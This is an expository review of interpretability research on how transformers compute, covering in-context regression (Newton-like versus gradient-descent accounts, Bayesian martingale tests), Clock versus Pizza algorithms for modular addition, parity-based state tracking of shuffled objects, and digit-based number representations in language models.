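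Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient-descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. This growth rules out plain gradient descent at one step per layer, even though gradient descent would eventually reach the same answer.

Another second-order method, BFGS, showed the same steady relationship with the layers. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They note that later researchers found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. The Bayesian and ridge accounts also remain possible, because they specify the final estimate but not how fast the network approaches it.

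Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. Their construction would fit only four iterations into 12 layers, but the trained 12-layer network performed about as well as 21 iterations, so it must be doing something more compact. Each layer's readout is also a kind of probe, so a good prediction at layer 6 doesn't show that layer 7 refines that prediction.

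In another experiment, the inputs had 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these problems, while the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations. This is more evidence against the transformer using plain gradient descent. But the training and test prompts apparently came from the same distribution, so the experiment doesn't show how a network trained on ordinary inputs would handle these.

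### Two priors and a changing strategy

A network can also depart from ridge regression because it has a different prior. Suppose that in training the hidden weight is always either 1 or −1, equally often, and the noise has variance 1. The Bayesian estimate is then tanh(Σxy), which always lies between −1 and 1. For a prompt with a hidden weight of 3, Σx² = 5 and Σxy = 15, this estimate is almost exactly 1, while the ridge estimate is 2.5. Both estimates are Bayesian, but their priors allow different weights.

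*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained on a limited set of tasks. It compares a memorising predictor, whose prior contains only the training tasks, with a generalising one, whose prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. In regression, the generalising predictor is ridge regression. Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network often generalised first and later switched to memorising.

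To explain this, they predicted a network's output with a weighted average of the two predictors. The log odds in favour of memorising are

γN^(1−α)ΔL − complexity cost

where N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data. The complexity cost depends on how much longer the memorising predictor's code and data are after compression. Early in training the cost dominates and the simpler, generalising predictor wins. Later the better fit can outweigh it.

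The model has three adjustable numbers: α and γ in the formula, and a third in the complexity cost. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these across checkpoints from 11 training runs. Averaged over many versions of the set-up, the model accounted for 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions. This fit is impressive, and it also limits how freely a defender of the Bayesian account can choose a prior to explain each new error.

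Still, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model to the networks' outputs without access to the weights, and they did not intervene on internal variables. The generalising part could be ridge regression computed by direct division, many steps of gradient descent or a few Newton iterations. The fit also covers only prompts from the training tasks, and they leave extending it to new tasks for later work. They reasonably conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, so "Bayesian" alone is too loose to be a candidate mechanism.

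### Pretrained models and the order of the examples

Shen and colleagues object that none of this necessarily applies to ordinary language models. The regression networks train only on lists of examples from the kind of task they will face, while a language model trains on natural text and develops in-context learning as a by-product. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training on natural text will find them.

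This objection seems right about the gap in the evidence, though one of its supporting arguments is weaker. Shen and colleagues point out that the weights von Oswald and colleagues constructed are almost all zeros, unlike the weights of Meta's LLaMA. But the construction only requires certain products of weight matrices to match, so the individual matrices needn't contain all those zeros.

The main test concerned the order of the examples. Ridge regression, Bayesian inference that treats the examples as interchangeable, and gradient descent that uses all of them at each step give the same result in any order, because the sums Σxy and Σx² don't depend on order. The result of gradient descent on one example at a time can depend on their order. Take two examples with x = 1, one with y = 1 and one with y = 0, and let η = 1/3. The Bayesian estimate and a full gradient step both give 1/3. Using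 the examples one at a time gives 2/9 if the y = 1 example comes first and 1/3 if it comes last.

Shen and colleagues put eight labelled news items in LLaMA-7B's prompt in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They compared this with fine-tuning the model on the same examples, which changes its weights by gradient descent. In-context learning was more sensitive to order than fine-tuning, including when fine-tuning processed the examples in sequence.

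This result rules out the exact form of every method that ignores the order of the examples. Randomness in choosing the next word can't explain the result, because the researchers compared the probabilities themselves, but a systematic limitation in carrying out such a method can. For example, a network that approximates the two sums but gives extra weight to recent examples will be sensitive to order while otherwise behaving much like ridge regression.

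The comparison with sequential gradient descent is less decisive. Akyürek and colleagues, and von Oswald and colleagues, proposed that a network updates a small model held in its activations, which differs from fine-tuning the language model. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned some plausible subsets of the weights and again found a clear difference from in-context learning, but they acknowledge that they could not search every possible subset. They most clearly refuted the idea that examples in the prompt have the same effect as fine-tuning on them.

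### The martingale test

If a Bayesian treats coin tosses as interchangeable, imagining more tosses should not, on average, change the probability they give to heads. Suppose they start with a uniform prior on the coin's bias and see three heads in four tosses. They then put the probability of heads at 2/3. An imagined fifth toss would be heads with probability 2/3, raising the estimate to 5/7, or tails with probability 1/3, lowering it to 4/7. The average is (2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 2/3, the same as before. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

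In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether six language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4, all since superseded, learn from examples in the prompt by Bayesian inference. They gave each model a series of outcomes, had it generate more, and checked whether its predictions drifted as it processed its own output. To decide how much drift to allow, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian reference model.

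With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the permitted range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. With 100 generated tosses, models left the range more often. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution (100 in the prompt and 50 generated), every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task using short texts that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses. As the amount of data grew, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would.

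Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their results do falsify it for exact inference on interchangeable data. But a Bayesian who suspects that a coin's bias changes over time doesn't have to satisfy the martingale property, and the predictions of a model trained on natural text might reasonably reflect a similar assumption.

Noise can also produce a failure. A system might see 15 heads in 50 tosses and estimate the coin's bias perfectly, but swap heads and tails 10% of the time when it writes a toss down. It will produce heads with probability 0.346 at first. Because it then reads its own corrupted tosses as real data, that probability rises on average to 0.358 after 25 of them and 0.376 after 100. Falck and colleagues anticipated such errors, so they kept the generated sequences short, discarded outliers and looked for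 violations larger than they would expect from an approximation. Their results make a nearly exact Bayesian less plausible, but they can't exclude every approximate one.

Passing the martingale test would not have shown that a model was doing Bayesian inference either. A system could keep a running estimate and move it a tenth of the way toward each new result. Imagined tosses wouldn't change this estimate on average, so the system would satisfy the martingale property. But its estimate would depend on the order of the tosses, and it would never become more certain, so it would fail the check on uncertainty. Falck and colleagues say that the martingale property is only a necessary condition for this kind of Bayesian inference.

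### Bayesian updating within the limits of attention

The hypothesis that a network is "approximately Bayesian" is more useful if it specifies the approximation. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, specified one for a prediction task other than regression. A source moves between three hidden states and emits one of three tokens, with each state favouring a different token. The ideal predictor updates its beliefs about the hidden state one token at a time. An attention layer handles the earlier tokens in parallel, so the researchers proposed that it adds up a separate correction for each one.

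Suppose for simplicity that the state never changes, that all three states are equally likely at first, and that each state emits its own token 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. One token raises the probability of its state from 1/3 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. After two of the same token, Bayes' rule gives 0.818, while adding that correction to 1/3 twice gives 0.867. After three, Bayes' rule gives 0.931 and the sum is 1.133, which is too large to be a probability.

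In the actual task the state does change, so corrections from older tokens have to shrink. If x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states, the predicted factor is 1 − 3x per position. Piotrowski and colleagues found this decay in the attention patterns of trained networks. They also found the predicted intermediate values in the residual stream after attention, which the next component moved toward the proper Bayesian beliefs. The match was close over a middle range of settings and worse outside it.

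The theory also makes a prediction that a general claim about limited capacity would not. When x is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head shouldn't be enough. Networks with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely and predict worse, and adding a second head fixed this.

Piotrowski and colleagues changed the architecture and retrained the networks, which is good evidence for the proposed constraint. The rest of their evidence comes from activations, attention patterns and weights, not activation patching. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) gives a similar account of inference about hidden causes, in which a normalisation step turns a belief in the residual stream into an approximate Bayesian probability. Both papers describe internal quantities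 that a researcher could swap between prompts.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) intervenes on the network by patching a small part of the activation space, chosen in advance from its theory, and compares the effect with matched controls. It also warns that such a patch can steer the output even if the network doesn't normally use that part of the space. The patched part is meant to represent the concept behind the examples, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a regression network uses Newton's method or gradient descent.

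A test of that kind could overwrite a running estimate and see whether the later layers correct it. Suppose Σxy = 6 and Σx² = 5, so the Bayesian estimate of the weight is 1, and a researcher changes the running estimate to 1.2 with two steps left. A network that had already finished the calculation by direct division would output 1.2. Gradient descent at η = 0.1 would bring the estimate back to about 1.03, and Newton's method to about 0.998.

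## Behavioural measurements fine enough to separate two algorithms

Besides checking whether a network's answers are right, researchers can examine the score it gives each possible answer and plot its accuracy against features of the input, such as length. If they have fully specified two rival algorithms, they can work out what results each would produce on these finer measurements. Researchers have done this for two small tasks, adding numbers on a clock face and tracking shuffled objects. In both, behaviour distinguished the algorithms much better than it did in the regression experiments.

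### Modular addition without mistakes

In modular addition, numbers start again once they reach a fixed limit, called the modulus, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. For *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with a modulus of 59. They trained each network on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums and kept only the networks that got all the remaining sums right. These networks leave no errors to interpret, and any algorithm that adds correctly would give the same answers.

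A network gives each of the 59 possible answers a number called a logit and chooses the answer with the highest logit. The logits also determine the probability of each answer. Two networks can therefore choose the same answer every time but by different margins, so their output probabilities differ.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The two algorithms that Zhong and colleagues compared begin the same way. Training arranges the vectors for the input numbers evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. If consecutive numbers are an angle w apart, the number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa). On an ordinary clock, w is 30°.

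The Clock algorithm adds the two angles:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to get the point at the angle w(a + b), using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. Score each possible answer c by how well its own point lines up with the result.

The score for c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other.

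Nanda and colleagues had already found this algorithm in a similar transformer. It needs a way to multiply one input by the other, and attention can provide one. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another in which they fixed all the attention weights to be equal, so that attention could only add. The second network still learned to add perfectly, using a procedure they named the Pizza:

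1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Take the midpoint of the straight line between them.
3. Find the direction of the midpoint from the centre, and double its angle.
4. Score each possible answer c as in the Clock.

The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so it lies on a line through the centre at half the angle the network needs. The line extends in both directions. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both make 4, but the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock and the midpoint of 7 and 9 towards 8 o'clock. The network has to treat these opposite directions alike, and absolute values do that. They also double the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Each answer then corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name comes from. The final score is approximately

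|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference between the inputs.

### Opposite hours

Four sums on a 12-hour clock that all make 8 show what the factor does.

| Sum | Difference | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 6 + 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 + 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

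On a clock face, 7 and 1 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The pairs 8 and 2, and 9 and 3, have the same midpoint, although the three sums are different (8, 10 and 12). At the centre every possible answer scores zero, so a Pizza algorithm that uses a single circle cannot distinguish the correct answer from the others.

A second circle can help the network distinguish such pairs. Suppose it places neighbouring numbers 60° apart, so that the numbers go round twice. Then 1 and 7 land on the same spot, and 4 and 10 land together on the opposite side. The midpoints of the two pairs, which coincided on the first circle, are now as far apart as possible, so the network can output 8 for 1 + 7 and 2 for 4 + 10. Zhong and colleagues found companion circles like this in their Pizza network, though by the end of training these contributed little to its answers.

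The network mostly relied on three circles, on which consecutive numbers are 17, 3 and 44 places apart out of 59. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but inputs that differ by 26 are nearly so on the first circle. The factor there is only 0.03, but it is 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two. If the three circles count equally, the right answer scores 0.90 and no wrong answer scores more than 0.82. The network still gets the sum right, and only the small margin shows that the first circle contributed almost nothing.

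### The measurements that separated them

Zhong and colleagues turned the factor into a measure they call distance irrelevance. It is the average standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among sums with the same difference, a − b, divided by the logit's standard deviation over all sums. In an ideal Pizza, the logit is the same for all sums with the same difference, so the measure is zero. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85. If the standard deviation is similar at every difference, a − b accounts for about 97% of the logit's variance in the first network and about 28% in the second.

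The other measure, gradient symmetricity, requires access to the network's internals. It compares how a logit responds to a small change in the vector for *a* with how it responds to the same small change in the vector for *b*. A Pizza first adds the two vectors, so both changes have the same effect. In a Clock, the effects generally differ, because the effect of changing one factor in a product depends on the other factor. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the fixed-attention network scored 99% and the other network scored 33%.

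They also removed all but one of the circles from the input vectors. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles kept, its accuracy was 91.4% (elsewhere the paper gives 99.7%). The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the inputs, and it reached 100% with three circles. With a circle isolated in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in all its logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

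This is strong evidence against the Clock in the fixed-attention network. The intact network made no errors, but the intervention produced some, and they occurred where the Pizza predicts them. The same weakness was already visible in the intact network's logits, but a researcher would have needed the Pizza formula to know to plot them against a − b.

The evidence is less specific about the steps. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric sum built from the coordinates of the two points contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), so the factor appears in every procedure that adds the two points first, whatever it does next. For each answer, one such procedure would project the midpoint onto the half-angle direction and take the absolute value. It has the same factor but different logits for the wrong answers, so the full set of logits can rule it out. To find out how a network doubles the angle,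 Zhong and colleagues had to trace the weights of another network without attention, where they found dozens of hidden units that together approximate the doubling.

Clock and Pizza are also not the only possible algorithms. Only 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines, three-dimensional curves or other arrangements that Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Distance irrelevance can therefore distinguish Clock from Pizza only after someone has checked that the network uses circles.

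### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 belongs to both groups.

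A prime modulus such as 59 has no exact groups of this kind, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate ones. A typical neuron responds to a band of answers close together on one circle. Another circle puts the numbers in a different order, so its neurons respond to a different band. The right answer is the one that all the active bands contain. They prove that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks fit that prediction well.

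McCracken and colleagues compare the two algorithms to two programs for the same search method that store their data differently. By that comparison, whether the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms depends on how much detail the description includes. If a mechanism consists of parts and causal steps, they differ, since the Clock multiplies and the Pizza averages. This difference matters to someone who wants to shrink a network by removing circles, because a Pizza will start to fail on nearly opposite inputs. Someone studying whether separately trained networks arrive at similar strategies could reasonably ignore it. McCracken and colleagues may well be right that the strategy is shared, but the logits would still separate its two versions.

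In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that networks with ordinary attention don't run the Clock at all. They trained 703 networks of each type and found that neurons in both responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together on the relevant circle. They also examined the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. The inputs to its neurons formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, rather than the circle that the Clock requires. Neither distance irrelevance nor gradient symmetricity always distinguished the two types.

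If so, one of the two candidate mechanisms would be absent from the trained networks, and the dispute isn't only about levels of description. But part of the argument assumes that every first-layer neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, with similar phases. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the Clock can't occur under this assumption, but the assumption already excludes most of what makes a Clock, because a product of the inputs is not a sum of that kind. They support the assumption with measurements, but they also report that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks carry an additional wave in a + b, which adding the points can't produce. The two types of network also differed strongly as groups on gradient symmetricity, although individual networks overlapped.

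These results fit a continuum better than two separate algorithms or a single one. Zhong and colleagues suggested that some networks might run a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks' scores moved from one end of their measures to the other. The 28% of variance that a − b may explain in their ordinary-attention network also suggests that it was not a pure Clock. The measures still show how far a network's mechanism relies on adding its inputs and how far on multiplying them.

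### Keeping track of shuffled objects

The network does make errors on the second task. Three objects start in the order ABC and are rearranged repeatedly. The network reads the list of moves and has to give the current order, or state, after each one. Three objects have six possible orders, and five have 120.

Every order also has a parity, which is even if an even number of swaps produces it from the starting order, and odd otherwise. ABC, BCA and CAB are even, and BAC, ACB and CBA are odd. Each move is likewise even or odd, and the current order is odd exactly when the number of odd moves so far is odd. Making the same moves in a different sequence can therefore change the state but not its parity.

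Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe four algorithms that a transformer might use. One applies the moves one at a time, with one layer for each. Another finds the answer for three objects in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. The networks they trained matched neither.

The third candidate, the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring moves into larger ones. Move 1 followed by move 2 amounts to a single rearrangement, as does move 3 followed by move 4, so the network can work out both at once and then combine them. The number of moves combined doubles with every layer, so eight moves take three layers and a hundred take seven.

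The fourth, the parity-associative algorithm, splits the state into two parts. Early layers find the parity by counting odd moves. The network builds up the remaining information, which for three objects is a choice among three possibilities, separately by the same doubling process.

### What patching and probing should show

Li and colleagues worked out what result each algorithm would produce under an intervention they call prefix patching. They change the first move in a list and run the network on the altered list. At a chosen layer, they replace the activations at every position up to some point with those from the original run. They then measure how many positions they have to restore to get the original answer back.

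For the associative algorithm and a list of eight moves, the answer doubles with each layer.

| Layers completed | Moves combined at the last position | Positions to restore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 and 8 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 |

After two layers, position 4 holds the combined effect of the first four moves, which the last position will use next. Restoring positions 1 to 3 at that layer has no effect, because the altered move has already affected position 4. If the network applied one move per layer, the stretch of positions that must be restored would instead grow by one per layer.

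The parity-associative algorithm predicts the same doubling when the original and altered lists end in states with the same parity. When the parities differ, restoring part of the list should no longer be enough after the early layers, because the last position already has the altered list's parity. The patch should then restore everything except parity, so the network's answer should have the wrong parity.

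The two algorithms also imply different results for probes. In both, a probe for the state should work on longer and longer lists at deeper layers. A probe for parity should work on the whole list after a few layers in a parity-associative network, but in an associative network it shouldn't work before the probe for the state does.

To test these predictions, Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of 100 moves, mostly using Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The patching results fell into two groups, one for each algorithm. In the parity-associative group, patches at intermediate layers did produce answers with the wrong parity. Each network's probing pattern always matched the same algorithm as its patching pattern. Only the parity-associative networks had attention heads in their early layers that attended mainly to odd moves.

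Training the same model on the same data in a different order could change which algorithm it learned, so nobody could have inferred the algorithm from the task, the architecture and the training data. GPT-2 models divided roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they hadn't.

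### Parity that outlasts the state

The two groups of networks also made different errors. Both groups were almost perfect up to some list length, usually close to the length of the training lists, and then got sharply worse. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, once for the state and once for its parity. The two lengths were the same in the associative networks, but in the parity-associative networks the parity stayed accurate on longer lists than the state did.

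With three objects, whether the network still has the parity after losing track of the state affects both how many errors it makes and which ones. Suppose the right answer is BCA. If the network still has the parity, it will answer ABC, BCA or CAB, and will be right a third of the time by chance. If it has lost the parity too, it could give any of the six orders.

| What the network still has | Parity correct | State correct, three objects | State correct, five objects |
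|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/120 |
| Parity only | 1 | 1/3 | 1/60 |

These fractions assume that the network guesses evenly among the remaining orders. Li and colleagues found that a probe at about the second layer of the parity-associative networks gave the correct state the same probability, 1/3.

The pattern appears early in training. Networks that went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm got the parity right along the whole list before learning the states, while in associative networks the two improved together. In later experiments, Li and colleagues therefore sorted networks by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, instead of waiting for the full patching and probing results.

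### What the length curves identify

The errors can distinguish very strongly between the two algorithms. Of the five wrong orders of three objects, two have the right parity. A network that had lost the parity and guessed evenly would therefore get the parity right in 40% of its wrong answers. Twenty wrong answers in a row with the right parity would favour a network that still has the parity by a factor of about 90 million.

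But the same twenty errors don't reveal how the network finds the rest of the state. It could count odd moves in its early layers and then apply the moves one at a time, or it could look up memorised stretches of the list. Either method would leave the same errors as the parity-associative algorithm if it failed at the same length. The "parity" in the algorithm's name can be inferred from the errors, but the evidence for "associative" came from patching, which showed the doubling pattern when the two lists had the same parity.

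The other error pattern is even less specific. A network that applied one move per layer would lose the state and the parity together when it ran out of layers, just as an associative network does. Here too, patching ruled out the step-by-step method.

Li and colleagues describe the signatures, including the ones from patching and probing, as necessary but not sufficient, and they expect the real mechanism to be more complicated. They deliberately leave vague how the parity-associative algorithm combines the non-parity information, because different training runs seem to represent this information differently. They suspect that some networks rely partly on memorisation for this step.

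Sorting networks by their errors was reasonable because patching had already shown which algorithm went with each error pattern in networks of this kind. The inference is less secure when the training changes. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained networks to report only the parity before training them on the full task. Judged by their length curves, these networks belonged to the parity-associative group. But a network trained this way might well get the parity right on longer lists than the full state, whatever method it used to compute the rest of the state. For these networks, the curves are therefore good evidence of separate parity tracking but weaker evidence of the associative part of the algorithm.

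*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) studied the same kind of task with five objects and found signs that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each list length. If that happened here, a sudden fall in accuracy might reflect which lengths appeared in training rather than the length at which a general algorithm fails. Comparing parity with state at the same length largely avoids this problem, because both measurements come from the same lists.

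### Classes of states other than parity

Parity is one example of a more general pattern. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on many systems of moves. When sequences were too long for the networks to track the exact state, the networks often still identified a class of possible states and guessed almost evenly within it. If each class has f members, accuracy should then be 1/f, a prediction with no free parameters. Zhang and Li found accuracies of about 1/3 for three objects and 1/12 for four, as expected if the networks tracked only parity.

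A more informative case uses only the 12 even rearrangements of four objects. These all have the same parity, so parity can't help identify the state. Yet the networks' accuracy fell only to 1/4, while chance is 1/12. There are three ways to divide four objects into two pairs, and every even rearrangement moves these three pairings around a cycle by zero, one or two places. This sorts the 12 states into three classes of four, and the class after a list of moves depends only on the total number of places moved. One network got the class right 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98% of the time. Taken alone, the experiments with all the rearrangements of three or five objects might have suggested that transformers have a special method for parity, but these errors show that this description is too narrow.

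The order of the moves doesn't affect the classes in these examples. Zhang and Li prove that, for lists of three or more moves, the class is exactly the information available to a system that ignores order. They also prove that such a system's best possible accuracy on long random lists approaches 1/f. To test whether the networks were ignoring order, they shuffled the earlier moves, and the predictions hardly changed. This counts against any method that correctly applies the moves in turn at those lengths. It doesn't distinguish a running count from a single total over all the earlier positions, since shuffling affects neither.

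Some transformers go beyond such classes. One network with a different architecture, given only odd moves as input, tracked six classes of four states each, which do depend on the sequence. When it had the class right, its accuracy on the exact state was about 1/4, compared with the 1/12 that parity alone would have given. Both networks had lost the exact state, but the levels at which their accuracy plateaued showed that they had kept different amounts of information about it.

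*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports similar plateaus in other small transformers. In a task that combined the 12 even rearrangements with a separate count up to five, six training runs found the right class at least 99.9% of the time and the exact answer about 25% of the time. With five objects, the runs that learned parity scored between 1.5% and 2.0%, close to the predicted 1/60. The five-object result is weaker support, because a run counted as having learned parity only if its accuracy was near 1/60.

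Zhang and Li also tested whether a network uses the classes inferred from its behaviour. They used recurrent networks, which carry one internal state forward and update it after each move. The task was to track the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. A system that ignores the sequence can't beat chance on this task, and the transformers didn't beat it either beyond the lengths they tracked exactly. In the recurrent networks, Zhang and Li found a few directions of the internal state that encoded classes, in one case 20 classes of three rearrangements each. They ran a network on two different lists, swapped the components in those directions and continued both runs with the same moves. Each run's later predictions followed the class from the other list. This is stronger evidence than accuracy near 1/3 that the recurrent network carries the class forward and uses it.

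## Hypotheses drawn from errors that interventions supported

For the small networks above, researchers could write down rival algorithms before testing them. With a general-purpose language model, they often have only an odd pattern of mistakes and one explanation that seems to fit. Researchers have used interventions to test such explanations for sums with a single wrong digit and for wrong answers to questions that require combining two facts. In both cases, the results supported part of the explanation.

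### Sums with one wrong digit

The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, observed that a language model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the units digit. GPT-4o made similar errors on longer sums.

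They also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs below 1,000 that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171.

| Digit that differs | Gap between the numbers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 to 9 | 6% |
| Tens | 10 to 90 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 100 to 900 | 8% |

Levy and Geva inferred that the model represents a number as separate digits rather than as a single quantity. They argue that if it added whole quantities, noise would make its errors normally distributed around the right answer, so most errors would be small.

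Llama got about half of its sums of seven two-digit numbers right, but its errors alone can't show whether the fault is in storing the sum or in writing it out. Suppose a model stores 833 as one quantity and works out each digit separately when it answers, with a 20% chance of getting each one wrong. It will be right 0.8³ = 51% of the time, and 79% of its wrong answers will have exactly one wrong digit. A model that stores three separate digits and corrupts each of them 20% of the time will produce the same figures. Both models' results resemble Llama's.

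Llama 3 produces any number below 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't write these answers one digit at a time. But it still has to give one number token the highest logit. If tokens that share digits have similar vectors, a small disturbance at this last stage could turn 833 into 823.

A carrying mistake could also explain 823. The units in the example add up to 23, and a model that carried 1 instead of 2 would answer 823 even if it had stored every input digit correctly.

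The comparison task is harder to explain as a fault in writing the answer, because both numbers are already in the prompt. If the model compared two noisy quantities, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 921, but the error rate was similar whichever of the three digits differed. However, a model that compared precise quantities and had occasional lapses unrelated to size would produce the same pattern. The comparisons are therefore evidence against a very noisy quantity, but not against a single quantity in general.

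### Reading a digit and changing it

Levy and Geva looked for the digits inside the model by training probes that place each digit on a circle, with neighbouring digits 36° apart. The probes recovered every digit of a new number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B, another open model, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy mostly stayed below 20% for probes of digits in other bases, and a probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

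The failure in other bases is good evidence that base 10 is special. The failure on the whole number is weaker evidence, because that probe had to fit 2,000 numbers around one circle, only 0.18° apart, and could fail even if the model stored the quantity fairly accurately.

They then tested whether Llama uses the digits. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally completes with 375. At layer 3, they reversed the part of the activation that encodes one digit, moving the digit to the opposite side of its circle. This should add 5 to the digit and drop any carry, so a change to the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The same edit should also turn 325 into 375, whereas pushing the activation toward larger numbers could not produce both changes.

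Edits to the hundreds digit made the model produce the exact intended number in 15% of cases, compared with 10% for the tens digit and 15% for the units. About half of its answers differed from the intended number by at most one step of the edited digit. A comparable edit that treated the number as a point on a line produced the exact number less than 1% of the time.

The exact matches are the strongest part of this result, since a random number would match only 0.1% of the time. A near match in the units digit is stronger evidence than one in the hundreds digit, because "one step away" covers only about three numbers for the units digit but up to a fifth of all numbers below 1,000 for the hundreds digit.

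Still, most edits missed their exact target. Levy and Geva also had to multiply the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, so the edit may have pushed the activation far outside its normal range. They suggest that the model has other representations of the number, or that some information moves on before layer 3, either of which would explain why so many edits failed.

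The experiment also used a different task from the one that prompted the hypothesis, since adding zero only requires the model to copy a number. The result shows that digit information affects the copy, but not that damaged digits cause the errors in longer sums. A researcher could test that by disturbing the tens digit of one input in a seven-number sum and checking whether errors of exactly 10 became more common.

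### A larger circle would pass the same tests

The intervention also does not show which kind of circle the model uses. A circle for the tens digit has ten positions, with all the numbers from 40 to 49 at the same position. A model could instead arrange the last two digits, 00 to 99, around a circle at 3.6° intervals.

A probe for the tens digit would work on either circle, because on the larger one the numbers from 40 to 49 fill their own tenth of the circumference. The intervention would work too, since moving 75 to the opposite side of the larger circle gives 25, which again changes 375 to 325.

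The larger circle can also produce errors of exactly 10. Suppose the model stores 47 on this circle and its units digit, 7, on a smaller one. If noise shifts the reading on the larger circle to 53 but the smaller one still gives 7, the nearest number to 53 that ends in 7 is 57, which is 10 too high. So a code that places neighbouring numbers close together can produce the errors that Levy and Geva expected only from separate digits.

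Plotting the individual numbers could distinguish the two arrangements. On a circle for the tens digit, 40 and 49 should coincide, and 39 should be well apart from them. On the larger circle, 39 and 40 should be close together.

### Evidence for a single quantity

The main rival hypothesis is that the model encodes a number's size along a line. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes on Mistral and two LLaMA-2 models. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of them.

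They also pushed Mistral's activations along the probe's direction while the model answered addition problems. At the best layers, the answer increased in 73% of cases. This shows that the direction affects the answer, but any increase counted as a success, which is a much easier test to pass than changing 375 to exactly 325.

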